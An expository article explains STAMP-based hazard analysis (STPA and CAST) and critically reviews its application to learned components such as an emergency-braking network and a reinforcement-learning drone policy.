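# STPA and CAST applied to machine learning systems

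## How STAMP, STPA and CAST work

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could cause harm before it does, and Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is a method for explaining a loss that has already happened. Both rest on a theory of accidents, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Engineers have used STPA in aviation, nuclear power and NASA's space programme, as Rismani, Shelby and colleagues note in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022).

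More recently, researchers have tried both methods on systems that contain machine learning. These systems have learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Methods from aerospace and process engineering may not carry over to them.

### Safety as a control problem

Most older safety methods assume that accidents happen because something breaks. The engineer either estimates how often each component will fail and combines the estimates, or draws the chain of events that leads from one failure to the loss. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate such a chain with a tank: moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. The engineer then tries to prevent the accident by breaking the chain, for example with thicker walls or a barrier.

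This works only if the components operate independently and behave the same way in isolation as they do in the whole, there are no feedback loops, and interactions can be examined two at a time. Calculating a probability also requires that failures occur at random. A corroding tank comes close enough to meeting these conditions, but software does not, because it never wears out and always responds to the same inputs in the same way, whether or not that response is safe.

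Leveson and Thomas's account of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows what can be missed. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when very sensitive sensors on the legs signalled a landing. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor, so it registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

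The same pattern can involve people. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the ground but are dangerous in the air, so a safeguard lets them deploy only when switches detect weight on the wheels. When a Tupolev landed in Moscow in 2012, it touched down softly in a crosswind, the switches did not trip, and the reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as they always did, so they applied high engine power to stop sooner. This drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

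It is fair to say that the design failed in both cases, and STAMP still counts component failures as one kind of cause among several. But an engineer who looks for parts that might break is unlikely to notice a missing requirement.

Leveson's alternative is to look for whatever was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, and for the reason it did not. The basic unit is a feedback loop, in which a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. A controller is any person, team, organisation or program that decides on control actions. It chooses them using a process model, which is its belief about the state of what it controls, and a control algorithm, which is the rule or reasoning that turns the belief into an action. The word "belief" is figurative for machines. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) explains that in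 ordinary software the process model may be only the values of some variables. Many accidents happen when the process model does not match reality. For example, the lander's software had wrongly recorded a landing, and the Tupolev's pilots wrongly believed that the reversers were about to open.

Controllers also control other controllers. Air traffic control directs pilots, pilots direct the autopilot, and managers and regulators oversee them all. Laws, insurance and workplace culture count as control too. Safety is a property of this whole arrangement. A loss follows when the arrangement does not enforce the safety constraints, which are the conditions the system must meet to stay safe. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce those constraints, instead of by the probability and severity of failures.

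The theory is so broad that an investigator can find some missing or weak control after almost any accident, so accidents alone will hardly ever refute it. Its worth depends on whether people who use it find dangers they would otherwise have overlooked. Leveson and Thomas say this has happened in every comparison of STPA with fault trees, failure mode analysis and similar methods, though they developed STPA themselves.

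### The four steps of STPA

*An STPA Primer* (Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) uses a train door controller as an example small enough to follow from start to finish.

The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Here the loss is the injury or death of a passenger. From the losses follow the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough, and the doors have three:

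- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open when the train is moving or is not in a station.
- H-3: passengers or staff cannot get out in an emergency.

This meaning of "hazard" is narrower than the everyday one. A hazard is a state that nobody ever wants. A train's motion is not a hazard, even though people can fall out of a moving train, because trains have to move. A hazard also has to lie inside the system boundary, which encloses what the designers or operators can control. For a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not. The description of a hazard should not mention components. "Door sensor fails" is a possible cause, and writing it down this early narrows the search. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, for instance that the doors must stay closed while the train is moving.

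The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers and controlled processes with control actions going down and feedback coming up. In the simplest version, the door controller sits above the doors and can give four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. The safe choice depends on whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether someone is in the doorway and whether there is an emergency. These are the variables of the controller's process model, and each needs feedback. A light curtain and a force sensor detect obstructions, three sensors measure speed, one sensor on each side detects the platform, and other detectors respond to fire, smoke and toxic gas.

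The diagram shows functions, not hardware, so at this stage the door controller could be either a computer or a guard. An arrow means that a channel for commands exists, but the recipient may not follow them.

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A command is usually dangerous only in certain contexts. For example, opening a train's doors is normal at a platform but could kill someone in a tunnel at speed. A UCA therefore always combines a command with a context. It can take four forms, which the table applies to the command to open the doors.

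| Type of UCA | Example for "open doors" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | The controller does not open the doors when the train is stopped at a platform and a person is in the doorway | H-1 |
| | The controller does not open the doors when the train is stopped and there is an emergency | H-3 |
| Giving the command leads to a hazard | The controller opens the doors while the train is moving | H-2 |
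| | The controller opens the doors when the train is stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency | H-2 |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller opens the doors more than a set number of seconds after the train stops in an emergency | H-3 |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because "stop opening" is a separate command with its own analysis | – |

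The last type matters for commands that have a duration. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's automatic brakes come on at the right moment after landing but release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Thomas devised a procedure for filling in such tables without relying on inspiration. The analyst lists every combination of values in the process model and judges each one. Four variables with two values each give 2⁴ = 16 contexts in which the controller might not open the doors. Keeping the doors shut on a moving train leads to none of the three hazards, whatever the other variables are, so those eight contexts can be judged together. Combining contexts in this way leaves six rows.

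The procedure also reveals conflicts. For example, if a fire breaks out on a moving train, opening the doors and keeping them shut each create a hazard, and no rule for the door controller can prevent both. *An STPA Primer* instead proposes changes elsewhere in the system, so that passengers can escape into the next carriage and the brakes stop the train.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but that applies only to the categories. The analyst can still omit or misjudge a condition that matters. For example, if the table records a door only as open or closed, nobody will consider a door stuck halfway.

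Two rules for writing UCAs will matter when the controller is a learned component. First, the context in a UCA must describe the actual state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. "Opens the doors while the train is moving" is correct, whereas "opens the doors because it wrongly believes that the train has stopped" includes a cause, which belongs in the next step. Second, a UCA stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail.

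In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a UCA would occur or why a safe command would not take effect. Leveson and Thomas sort the reasons for a UCA into four groups: physical failure of the controller, an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe instruction from another controller, and a process model that does not match reality.

The doors of a moving train could open if its speed sensors measure only how fast the wheels turn. When the driver brakes on wet rails beside a platform, the wheels can lock while the train slides. All three speed sensors correctly detect that the wheels are at rest, the platform sensor correctly detects a platform, and the controller opens the doors. Measuring speed over the ground would help, but adding a fourth wheel sensor would not, because it would give the same reading. In a scenario involving the control algorithm, the programmers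 might have let the fire alarm open the doors without a speed check. In a scenario where a safe command has no effect, the controller might order the doors open after a crash when the door motor has lost power.

Designers need the scenarios more than any other part of the analysis, because the scenarios point to what has to change. They also come with the least guidance. *An STPA Primer* says that finding causes takes the most thought and experience, and that some analysts stop once they have their table of UCAs.

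The analyst never calculates how likely any of this is. *An STPA Primer* argues that a single figure for a complex system can only come from leaving out the causes for which no probabilities exist, and that such a figure makes people complacent. Someone with two hundred scenarios and a limited budget can therefore rank them by how bad the loss would be, but the method doesn't help them estimate how often to expect it.

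### The five parts of CAST

CAST applies the same ideas to a loss that has occurred. If the sliding train had injured a passenger, investigators would first assemble the basic information: the system and its boundary, the hazard, the safety constraint that should have prevented it, and the events, described without blaming anyone. They would then draw the control structure as it was at the time of the injury, from the doors and the driver up through the maintenance department and the operating company to the manufacturer and the regulator.

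In the third part, the investigators establish what each controller was responsible for, what it did or didn't do, and why that seemed right at the time, given the information it had and the pressures it faced. For example, the driver may have braked late because the timetable had no slack, and the manufacturer may have chosen wheel sensors after trials on a dry track.

In the fourth part, the investigators examine flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, a weak safety culture, or gradual changes that nobody reviewed. A mid-air collision over southern Germany in 2002 shows why examining each controller separately is not enough. Air traffic control told one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, while the onboard collision-avoidance systems gave the opposite instructions. Either set of instructions would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it.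 Instead, one crew followed air traffic control while the other followed its onboard system, so both aircraft descended. The fifth and last part is an improvement programme, with recommendations, people responsible for carrying them out, and some way to check that they work.

A CAST analysis differs from an ordinary investigation mostly in where it stops. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture notes, warns of "root cause seduction", the comforting assumption that every accident has one root cause. Investigators who assume this tend to settle on an operator's error or a technical fault, fix that, and see the same accident happen again. After the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, investigators could have stopped at the faulty alarms and level sensors or the operators' inadequate procedures. Leveson goes on to explain why those conditions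 existed: the company had deferred maintenance, its audits had identified serious risks that no one acted on, and staff who wanted to report safety problems were discouraged from doing so.

An investigation that looks for a culprit also stops early. Once investigators conclude that "the driver should have noticed", they don't go on to find out what the driver could see. Wong (2021) writes in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* that incident analyses in healthcare often end this way. Wong considers CAST more effective, but found that hospitals lack the time and knowledge to use it.

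### The early case for applying the methods to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) took seven lessons from Leveson's book and argued that people who build and govern AI had yet to learn them. One lesson is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Dobbe illustrates it with predictive policing. Engineers can adjust a model until its predictions pass a fairness test, but if officers keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, the outcome is still discriminatory. An analyst will see this only if the system boundary includes the police force and the origin of the data as well as the model.

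Dobbe also restates that a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act on the process and observe it, and a model of the process. A person who works with an AI system also needs a model of how that system behaves. Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system could act on the process because it informed real decisions. But its inputs were illegitimate, it contained no representation of how an accusation affects a household, and no safeguard ruled out unjustified accusations. Dobbe argues that the missing constraints would have been easy to see if the model of the process had included the families' finances and health.

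That may be so, but Dobbe knew the outcome, and the chapter contains no full STPA that could show whether an analyst would have seen them beforehand. The chapter is better evidence that the vocabulary fits AI than that the methods work on it. Dobbe also calls it naive to expect a straightforward application, because the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to formulate process models and control structures for them. Analysts who draw a control structure also set down who has power over whom, which is a reason to involve the people the system affects. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, took the argument further. It welcomed the report's mention of system safety but contrasted Leveson's approach with what it saw as a mainly technical understanding of safety.

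### What a learned component changes

Suppose the railway now uses a neural network to control the doors, with camera images as input and a command to open or close as output. The first three steps of STPA barely change. The hazards are the same, and "closes the doors while a person is in the doorway" is a UCA whether a guard, a program or a network controls the doors. The difficulties start in the fourth step, when the analyst has to explain why the UCA would happen.

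Leveson and Thomas list three ways a control algorithm can be flawed: programmers implement the specified algorithm badly, the specification is wrong, or the specified algorithm becomes inadequate over time. All three presuppose a specification, but nobody specifies how a neural network should decide. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs score well on a set of examples. STPA has always covered people, who are also controllers without a fixed algorithm, but an investigator can ask a person what the rule was and why it made sense to break it. This raises the question of whether analysts treat a learned component as software, as something like an employee, or as something else, and what they record as the cause when there is no rule to find fault with.

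In ordinary door software, the process model includes a variable that records whether the doorway is clear, and an engineer can look it up. The network may have no such variable, and whatever serves as its process model is implicit in its weights. If the doors close on someone, the network may have represented the doorway wrongly, or represented it correctly and still produced the wrong command. STPA classifies these as different causes, and they call for different remedies, but it is unclear whether anyone can tell them apart in practice.

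Dobbe points out that optimising a model can make unsafe outputs less probable but never guarantees their absence. Even a network that is wrong only once in ten thousand closings would be wrong a hundred times a day on a railway with a million daily closings. Safety constraints in STPA take the form "must not", and the method yields no probabilities. Analysts therefore need a way to write constraints for a component that everybody expects to be wrong occasionally, and a way to use its measured error rate.

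Finally, the controller changes over time. *An STPA Primer* says that engineers design an automated controller's algorithm in advance and seldom change it. If the railway retrains its network every month, it has a new controller every month, though the diagram still shows the same box. The new training data may also reflect what the old version did, as in Dobbe's policing example, where arrests in over-policed neighbourhoods become the data for the next model. This leaves open how long an analysis of such a system remains valid and who in the control structure should notice when it no longer is.

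## A neural network in an automatic emergency braking system

An automatic emergency braking system applies a vehicle's brakes when sensors detect that a collision is close. Most early systems followed fixed rules. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) used a version with a neural network as their test case in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. The paper surveys earlier work and proposes a modified method, DeepSTPA.

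The survey covers 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. It compares them from five perspectives, including the kind of system, the changes the analysts made to STPA and the processes they modelled. Qi and colleagues found that analysts modelled the system in operation but left out the process that produced the learned component and did not examine the functions inside it. DeepSTPA adds control loops for development, from data collection through training and testing to deployment. It also adds a model of what each layer of the network does, so that analysts can trace a fault to its root cause.

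### What standard STPA finds

Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, had already analysed emergency braking in a vehicle that needs no driver. They considered three kinds of accident: hitting something that can move, hitting something that cannot, and injuring passengers without a collision, for instance by braking too hard. The controller has one command, a braking force between 0 and 100%. Its UCAs include commanding no braking when the vehicle is closer to an object than the distance at which emergency braking has to start, and commanding too little force in the same situation.

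To find causes, Sharma and colleagues asked whether information could be missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed for the sensors, controller, brakes and vehicle. They considered four possible reasons: spoofing, component failure, unmet electrical requirements and communication failure. In one resulting scenario, poor image processing causes the system to predict an object's path incorrectly, so the controller sends no braking command.

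This is the closest the published examples come to describing an error in a learned component. The next step would be to ask why the image processing performed badly, but none of the four reasons covers a network trained on too few examples of pedestrians at night. Sharma and colleagues do include flaws in the creation of a control algorithm in their general diagram of causes, but the grid has no row for such flaws. They reported that the causes in their twelve scenarios began to repeat after three, and concluded that a more detailed control diagram would add nothing. That may be true for someone who writes requirements for a whole vehicle, but a team that has to improve the network learns only that it should work better.

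### From the brakes back to the training run

*Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the braking network that Qi and colleagues analysed. Its input is 15 numbers giving the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's relative position at each of the last five time steps. The network has five hidden layers. Every tenth of a second it outputs four numbers, which estimate the total future reward of no braking and of weak, medium and strong braking. The system takes the action with the highest estimate.

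The network learned its estimates by trial and error in a simulator, which computed a reward at every step:

r = −(αd² + β)Δv − (ηv² + λ)c

Here d is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, Δv is the speed lost in that step, v is the vehicle's speed, and c is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. The first term penalizes braking, especially far from the pedestrian, so that the vehicle does not stop for everyone standing on the pavement. The second term penalizes a collision heavily, and more so at high speed.

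Chae and colleagues did no hazard analysis, but they described the design in enough detail to trace a UCA through it. For example, if the vehicle brakes too weakly for a pedestrian who is already crossing, the immediate cause in the network is that its estimate for weak braking was higher than its estimate for strong braking. An analyst has to examine the network's training to explain why.

Chae and colleagues found one possible reason for the UCA. Each training batch contained 32 steps drawn at random from a memory of 10,000. Collisions were rare, so the batches seldom included any, and the network's behaviour kept fluctuating. They added a second memory that held only steps from collisions and drew ten of these for every batch. Training then converged after about 2,000 simulated encounters. The UCA therefore traces back to the choice of which experiences the network should learn from.

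An analyst can also find flaws in the reward on paper, before the network is trained. Chae and colleagues made the collision penalty depend on speed so that the vehicle would still slow down when it could no longer avoid the pedestrian. But with their published weights (α = 0.001, β = 0.1, η = 0.01, λ = 100), speed hardly changes the penalty, which is 102.8 points at 60 km/h and 100.1 at 10 km/h. Each 1 m/s reduction in speed adds a braking penalty of at least 0.1 points and reduces the collision penalty by at most 0.02v, where v is the speed in m/s. Below 5 m/s (18 km/h), braking before an unavoidable collision therefore adds more to the total penalty than it removes. The vehicle did brake fully in the unavoidable collisions that Chae and colleagues examined, so this flaw may never have affected its behaviour.

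A third set of decisions concerns the simulated world. The pedestrians in training crossed at 2 to 4 m/s, which is faster than most people walk. Testing partly made up for this, because the network also passed simulated versions of the tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, including one with a pedestrian at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s). The training encounters also gave the vehicle between 1.5 and 4 seconds before a collision. In 10,000 trials at each setting, the vehicle never hit the pedestrian when it had at least 1.5 seconds, but it hit them in 19% of trials at 1.1 seconds and 61% at 0.9. Chae and colleagues attributed these collisions to the vehicle going too fast to physically stop in time.

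DeepSTPA's additional loops add such decisions to the control structure, with the developers as controllers and the network in training as the controlled process. The developers' control actions include choosing the scenarios, setting the reward and releasing the network, and they receive learning curves and test results as feedback. "The developers release the network without testing it on pedestrians at walking pace" is then an ordinary UCA, with a context and a responsible party.

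Standard STPA allows all of this. Leveson's control structures can extend to manufacturers and regulators, so the gap that Qi and colleagues found is more a habit of analysts than a limit of the method. The habit still matters if it leads to analyses like the grid above, but the benefit of DeepSTPA is harder to measure when the standard method could include the same loops and components. Qi and colleagues compared their results with a standard STPA of emergency braking in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021). An analyst who draws more loops and components will nearly always list more ways for things to go wrong. To show that the extra entries are worth having, someone would have to check how many describe real dangers, and whether a careful analyst using the standard method would have missed them.

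The master's thesis *Safety analysis and deep reinforcement learning implementation* (Ercan, 2026) describes a small practical test of STPA. Ercan carried out the analysis before training a braking controller and used the results to choose the possible actions, the reward and the training scenarios. Ercan then trained two controllers with different algorithms. The first, which used the same type of algorithm as Chae and colleagues, earned high rewards in training, but in tests it braked early and hard whatever the situation. The second, which could vary the braking force continuously, braked more gradually as the risk grew. The STPA did not prevent the first controller's unsafe behaviour, although Ercan found that the links from hazards to design decisions helped to explain it. The choice of algorithm, also a development decision, made a large difference.

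### Can a layer have an unsafe control action?

The layer-by-layer part of DeepSTPA is more doubtful. The analyst must assign a function to each layer of the network and then ask how that layer's output could be unsafe.

The first problem is that a layer does not fit the definition of a controller. It only multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and passes the result on. It has no alternatives to choose from and gets no feedback about what happened to the vehicle. A layer's failure to detect the outline of a pedestrian may cause missed braking, but causes belong in the loss scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) keeps this separation and lists UCAs without trying to establish their causes. An analyst who lists a layer's errors as UCAs mixes the two steps, and may then look for the causes of a cause while believing they have identified more dangerous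 commands.

Moving the entries to the fourth step could fix this, but the layer might still not have the function that the analyst wrote down. Evidence on that question comes from interpretability research, which studies what networks compute internally.

Some evidence supports "early layers extract edges" as a rough description of a convolutional network, a type that scans an image with small filters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an early study of one such network. Its early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

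However, it is much too rough for a hazard analysis. An analyst needs to know which part of the network would have to fail for a pedestrian to go unnoticed, and individual parts seldom do only one thing. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that the images that activate a given neuron most strongly can show quite different things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that attempts to assign a concept to one part of a network will typically fail.

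Researchers who do find a mechanism usually describe it in units other than layers, such as features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the space of activations and may involve many neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network that implements a specific function. A circuit can run through several layers, and each of those layers may also take part in other circuits. Layers are convenient units because they appear in the code, but the network's functions don't necessarily divide along them.

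Qi and colleagues assigned one of their UCAs to a convolutional layer, but Chae and colleagues' braking network has none. All its layers are fully connected, so every node receives input from every node in the layer before. The network also has no edges to detect, because its input consists of speeds and positions, not images. The UCA therefore describes a function taken from image recognition in general, not one that this network performs. Chae and colleagues assumed that some other component had already located the pedestrian, with only slight measurement noise. That component may well contain a convolutional layer whose errors could cause a collision, but the fault would then lie in a different network, which the analyst would have to draw as a separate part of the control structure.

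Interpretability researchers have a way to catch such mistakes. They propose internal variables, derive predictions from them, and intervene on the model to see if the predictions hold (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). For the braking network, an analyst who thought the third layer represented the pedestrian's distance could change that layer's activations as if the pedestrian were closer, and check whether the vehicle braked harder. An experiment of this kind could turn a guess about a layer's function into a well-supported loss scenario in the hazard analysis.

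Even then, it isn't obvious how the developers would use it. Engineers can replace a faulty speed sensor, but they seldom repair one layer of a network by hand. They collect more data, change the reward or the architecture, and train the network again. The development loops already cover these decisions. Knowing which layer went wrong might help them choose, but for most purposes the analyst can reach the same remedy without knowing.

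### What later work kept

The closest successor, *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), kept the development loops and did the internal analysis one level higher. It analysed a system that steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and sometimes asks the driver to take over. The paper described five stages, from the design of simulated environments to deployment, and listed 14 representative UCAs.

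| Stage | UCAs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 | The simulated scenarios leave out vehicles that weave between lanes where ramps join and leave the motorway |
| Data preparation | 3 | The developers collect too little sensor data from bad weather at high speed |
| Training | 4 | Optimisation favours fast cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | 2 | The validator misses conflicting trajectories in dense traffic |
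| Deployment | 3 | The system does not ask the driver to take over when it leaves the conditions it was designed for |

Eleven of the 14 arise before the vehicle is on the road. Kou and colleagues say they would have missed most of the list if they had considered only operation. This claim follows almost directly from the choice of stages, and they did not have a second team try the standard method.

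*UniSTPA*'s internal analysis is more convincing than DeepSTPA's. *UniSTPA* refers to the model's "internal layers", but its UCAs concern modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. The developers train these modules together but give each one a purpose and an explicit interface. An analyst can therefore say what the perception module should deliver and check whether it did, which is impossible for the third hidden layer of the braking network.

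In one entry, the perception module does not reliably detect small obstacles on the road, such as debris or lost cargo. Kou and colleagues list three possible causes: too few examples in the training data, poor labels for small objects, and an architecture that is bad at extracting small moving targets. They then require a dedicated dataset with labelling standards, and an architecture that handles objects at several scales. "Insufficient detection" is a poor result rather than a command that anybody gave, so the analysis still partly confuses UCAs with causes. But each cause now leads to a step that a developer can take. The analysis involved no experiments on a trained model, so it provides no evidence that any of these causes was the actual one.

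Other researchers working on learned perception in vehicles concentrated on requirements for the whole component. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), which covers hazards that arise without any fault, describes an approach that uses STPA to derive safety requirements for perception components based on machine learning. It is hard to turn "detect pedestrians in time" into requirements a developer can train and test for, and to record which hazard each requirement came from. Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025), in *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, still counted this among the most significant challenges in the field.

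Kou and colleagues limited their method to modular systems. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, so the analyst again has no internal parts with a known purpose. The braking network presents the same problem on a smaller scale. *RL-STPA* (2026) tries to solve this problem by reinterpreting the steps of STPA for trained control policies.

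## A control policy trained by reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In this section, the policy is a neural network. During training, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result of its action. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

*RL-STPA*, which Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues published in April 2026, applies STPA to a policy of this kind. The network has no modules to analyse separately, and examining every combination of state and action at once would take too long. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide up the mission instead of the controller, and look for loss scenarios by experiment. (Despite its name, *STPA-RL* (2024) does the reverse: it trains an agent to search for loss scenarios in an ordinary system, the screen doors on a railway platform.)

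### The reinterpreted steps

| Step | What goes in | What the analyst does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose | The mission and its operating requirements | The same as in standard STPA | Losses, hazards and safety constraints |
| Divide the mission | Successful flights, expert knowledge, patterns of activity in the network | Splits the mission into phases | Subtasks, each with its own test |
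| Train and evaluate | A reward covering the whole mission, and a varied simulated environment | Trains one policy on everything, then tests it on each subtask | Success rates and safety measurements |
| Identify UCAs | Subtasks and test results | Applies the four types of UCA to each subtask | UCAs linked to hazards |
| Find loss scenarios | UCAs and the trained policy | Adds disturbances and looks for patterns in the failures | Conditions that go with each failure, and how often it happens |
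| Derive requirements | Loss scenarios | Decides where the policy is good enough and what its training lacked | Operating limits and changes to training |
| Apply countermeasures | The changes to training | Retrains the policy and returns to the second step | A new policy to analyse |

The demonstration system is a simulated quadcopter that delivers a package in a forest. It may fly at up to 15 m/s, must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and has to leave the package within 0.5 m of the target. The losses are injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone, and failure of the mission. The three hazards are:

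- H-1: the drone comes too close to an obstacle.
- H-2: the drone does not reach its destination.
- H-3: the drone does not recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

Both listed safety constraints concern H-1, so the other two hazards have no listed constraints. The mission has three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Senczyszyn and colleagues report results only for obstacle avoidance.

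### Judging a continuous stream of commands

A controller either gives a command such as "open the doors" or doesn't, but a policy like the drone's outputs something at every time step, and no single output corresponds to "avoid the tree". Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore treat "obstacle avoidance" as the control action. They list four UCAs: the agent does not provide obstacle avoidance when approaching an obstacle, provides it when there is no obstacle, provides it too late, or provides it with too little force.

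The analyst has to infer "obstacle avoidance" from the flight path. A drone that turns too late and one that turns too gently can follow almost the same path and hit the same tree, so the UCA recorded depends on the analyst's interpretation. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to the fourth UCA, which covers only control that is too weak, but they described control in wind as sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong.

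Standard STPA already accounts for the strength of a command. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* puts commands that are too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction under "giving the command leads to a hazard", and reserves the fourth type of unsafe control action for duration. One of its examples is an aircraft's automatic brakes braking too weakly after landing.

A similar UCA for the drone would need numbers in its context. Suppose the drone flies at speed v towards a tree at distance d and has to move sideways by s before it gets there. If it accelerates steadily, it needs a sideways acceleration of

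a = 2sv²/d²

To move 0.5 m sideways before it reaches the tree 5 m ahead, the drone needs a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² at a speed of 5 m/s, but 9 m/s² at its limit of 15 m/s. An analyst could use this calculation to set a minimum command for each speed and distance, with a margin for wind and sensor delay. A program could then check the flight log for UCAs without knowing whether the drone hit the tree.

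An earlier analysis contains a more general version of this idea. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, examined a planned flight test in which a network trained by reinforcement learning would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. They treated the network's stream of pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands as one control action. A safety filter between the network and the aircraft replaces each command with the nearest one that meets a set of constraints:

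u_act = argmin ‖u_des − u‖² subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

Here u_des is the command the network outputs, x is the state of the aircraft, and each BCᵢ is a constraint, such as keeping a safe distance or staying inside the permitted airspace. The constraints account for future motion, so they also rule out approaching the lead aircraft too fast to slow down in time.

The filter works as a definition of an unsafe control action (UCA), though Hobbs and colleagues did not offer it as one. Under this definition, a command is unsafe in a given state if it breaks a constraint. This covers only dangers that someone has expressed as a formula. For example, the filter has no constraint for the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so a safety pilot on board has to watch for it.

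The analysis barely explains why the network would give an unsafe command. It lists only one cause, "training that does not consider safety constraints", and the remedy is to add penalties to the training or to use the filter during it. Hobbs and colleagues did the analysis before anyone had built the system, so they had no policy to test.

### Testing the drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues did have a policy to test. They trained it for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In the obstacle test, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point on the other side. They flew 20 episodes and scored each approach with a penalty that rises from 0 at the minimum separation to 5 at contact:

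penalty = −5 × (d_thresh − d_lidar)/d_thresh

Here d_thresh is the minimum separation and d_lidar is the measured distance to the obstacle. They then repeated the test with a cluster of three trees and with one tree in increasing wind.

| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
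| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles of the size it had trained on.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the hazards that Senczyszyn and colleagues listed. Even in still air with one tree, where every flight succeeded, the drone came closer than the minimum separation. They noted that this did not lead to a loss, but breaching the minimum separation is hazard H-1 whether or not a loss follows. Their operating limit therefore allows conditions in which H-1 has already occurred.

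Finding the close passes counts in favour of the method. The analysts measured separation because it was on their list of hazards, and a developer who looked only at the success rate would have missed the problem. The failures in wind are weaker evidence, because any developer who tested the drone in wind would have found them. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that standard evaluations might miss such problems, but they did not run one for comparison.

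The wind limit also needs someone to enforce it. A standard control structure would include an operator, and "the operator launches the drone when the wind is above 4.5 m/s" would be a UCA. *RL-STPA* replaces the control structure with subtasks, so its analysis omits the operator. An analyst could easily keep both the control structure and the subtasks. Testing subtasks separately also leaves out the transitions between them, such as when a drone reaches the first tree at an awkward angle after a fast approach.

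### How much of the danger testing can find

Even if all 20 flights succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With one failure in 20, as at 4.5 m/s, it could be as high as 22%.

Rarer failures take many more random tests to find. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained agents on four standard simulated tasks until they seldom failed, then ran 100,000 random tests on each. The agent that balanced a pole on a cart failed 226 times, the one that landed a spacecraft 164 times, the one that drove a car up a hill 56 times, and the walking robot 112 times. Random testing needed between 492 and 2,177 attempts on average to find a first failure. Twenty random tests of the pole-balancing agent would find no failures 96% of the time.

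Trying every combination of disturbances is not practical either. *RL-STPA* proposes eight kinds, including sensor noise, a partly blocked field of view, slow motors, wind and fog. With five levels of each, there are 390,625 combinations, and testing each combination 20 times would take nearly 8 million flights. The published results cover only wind and the number of trees.

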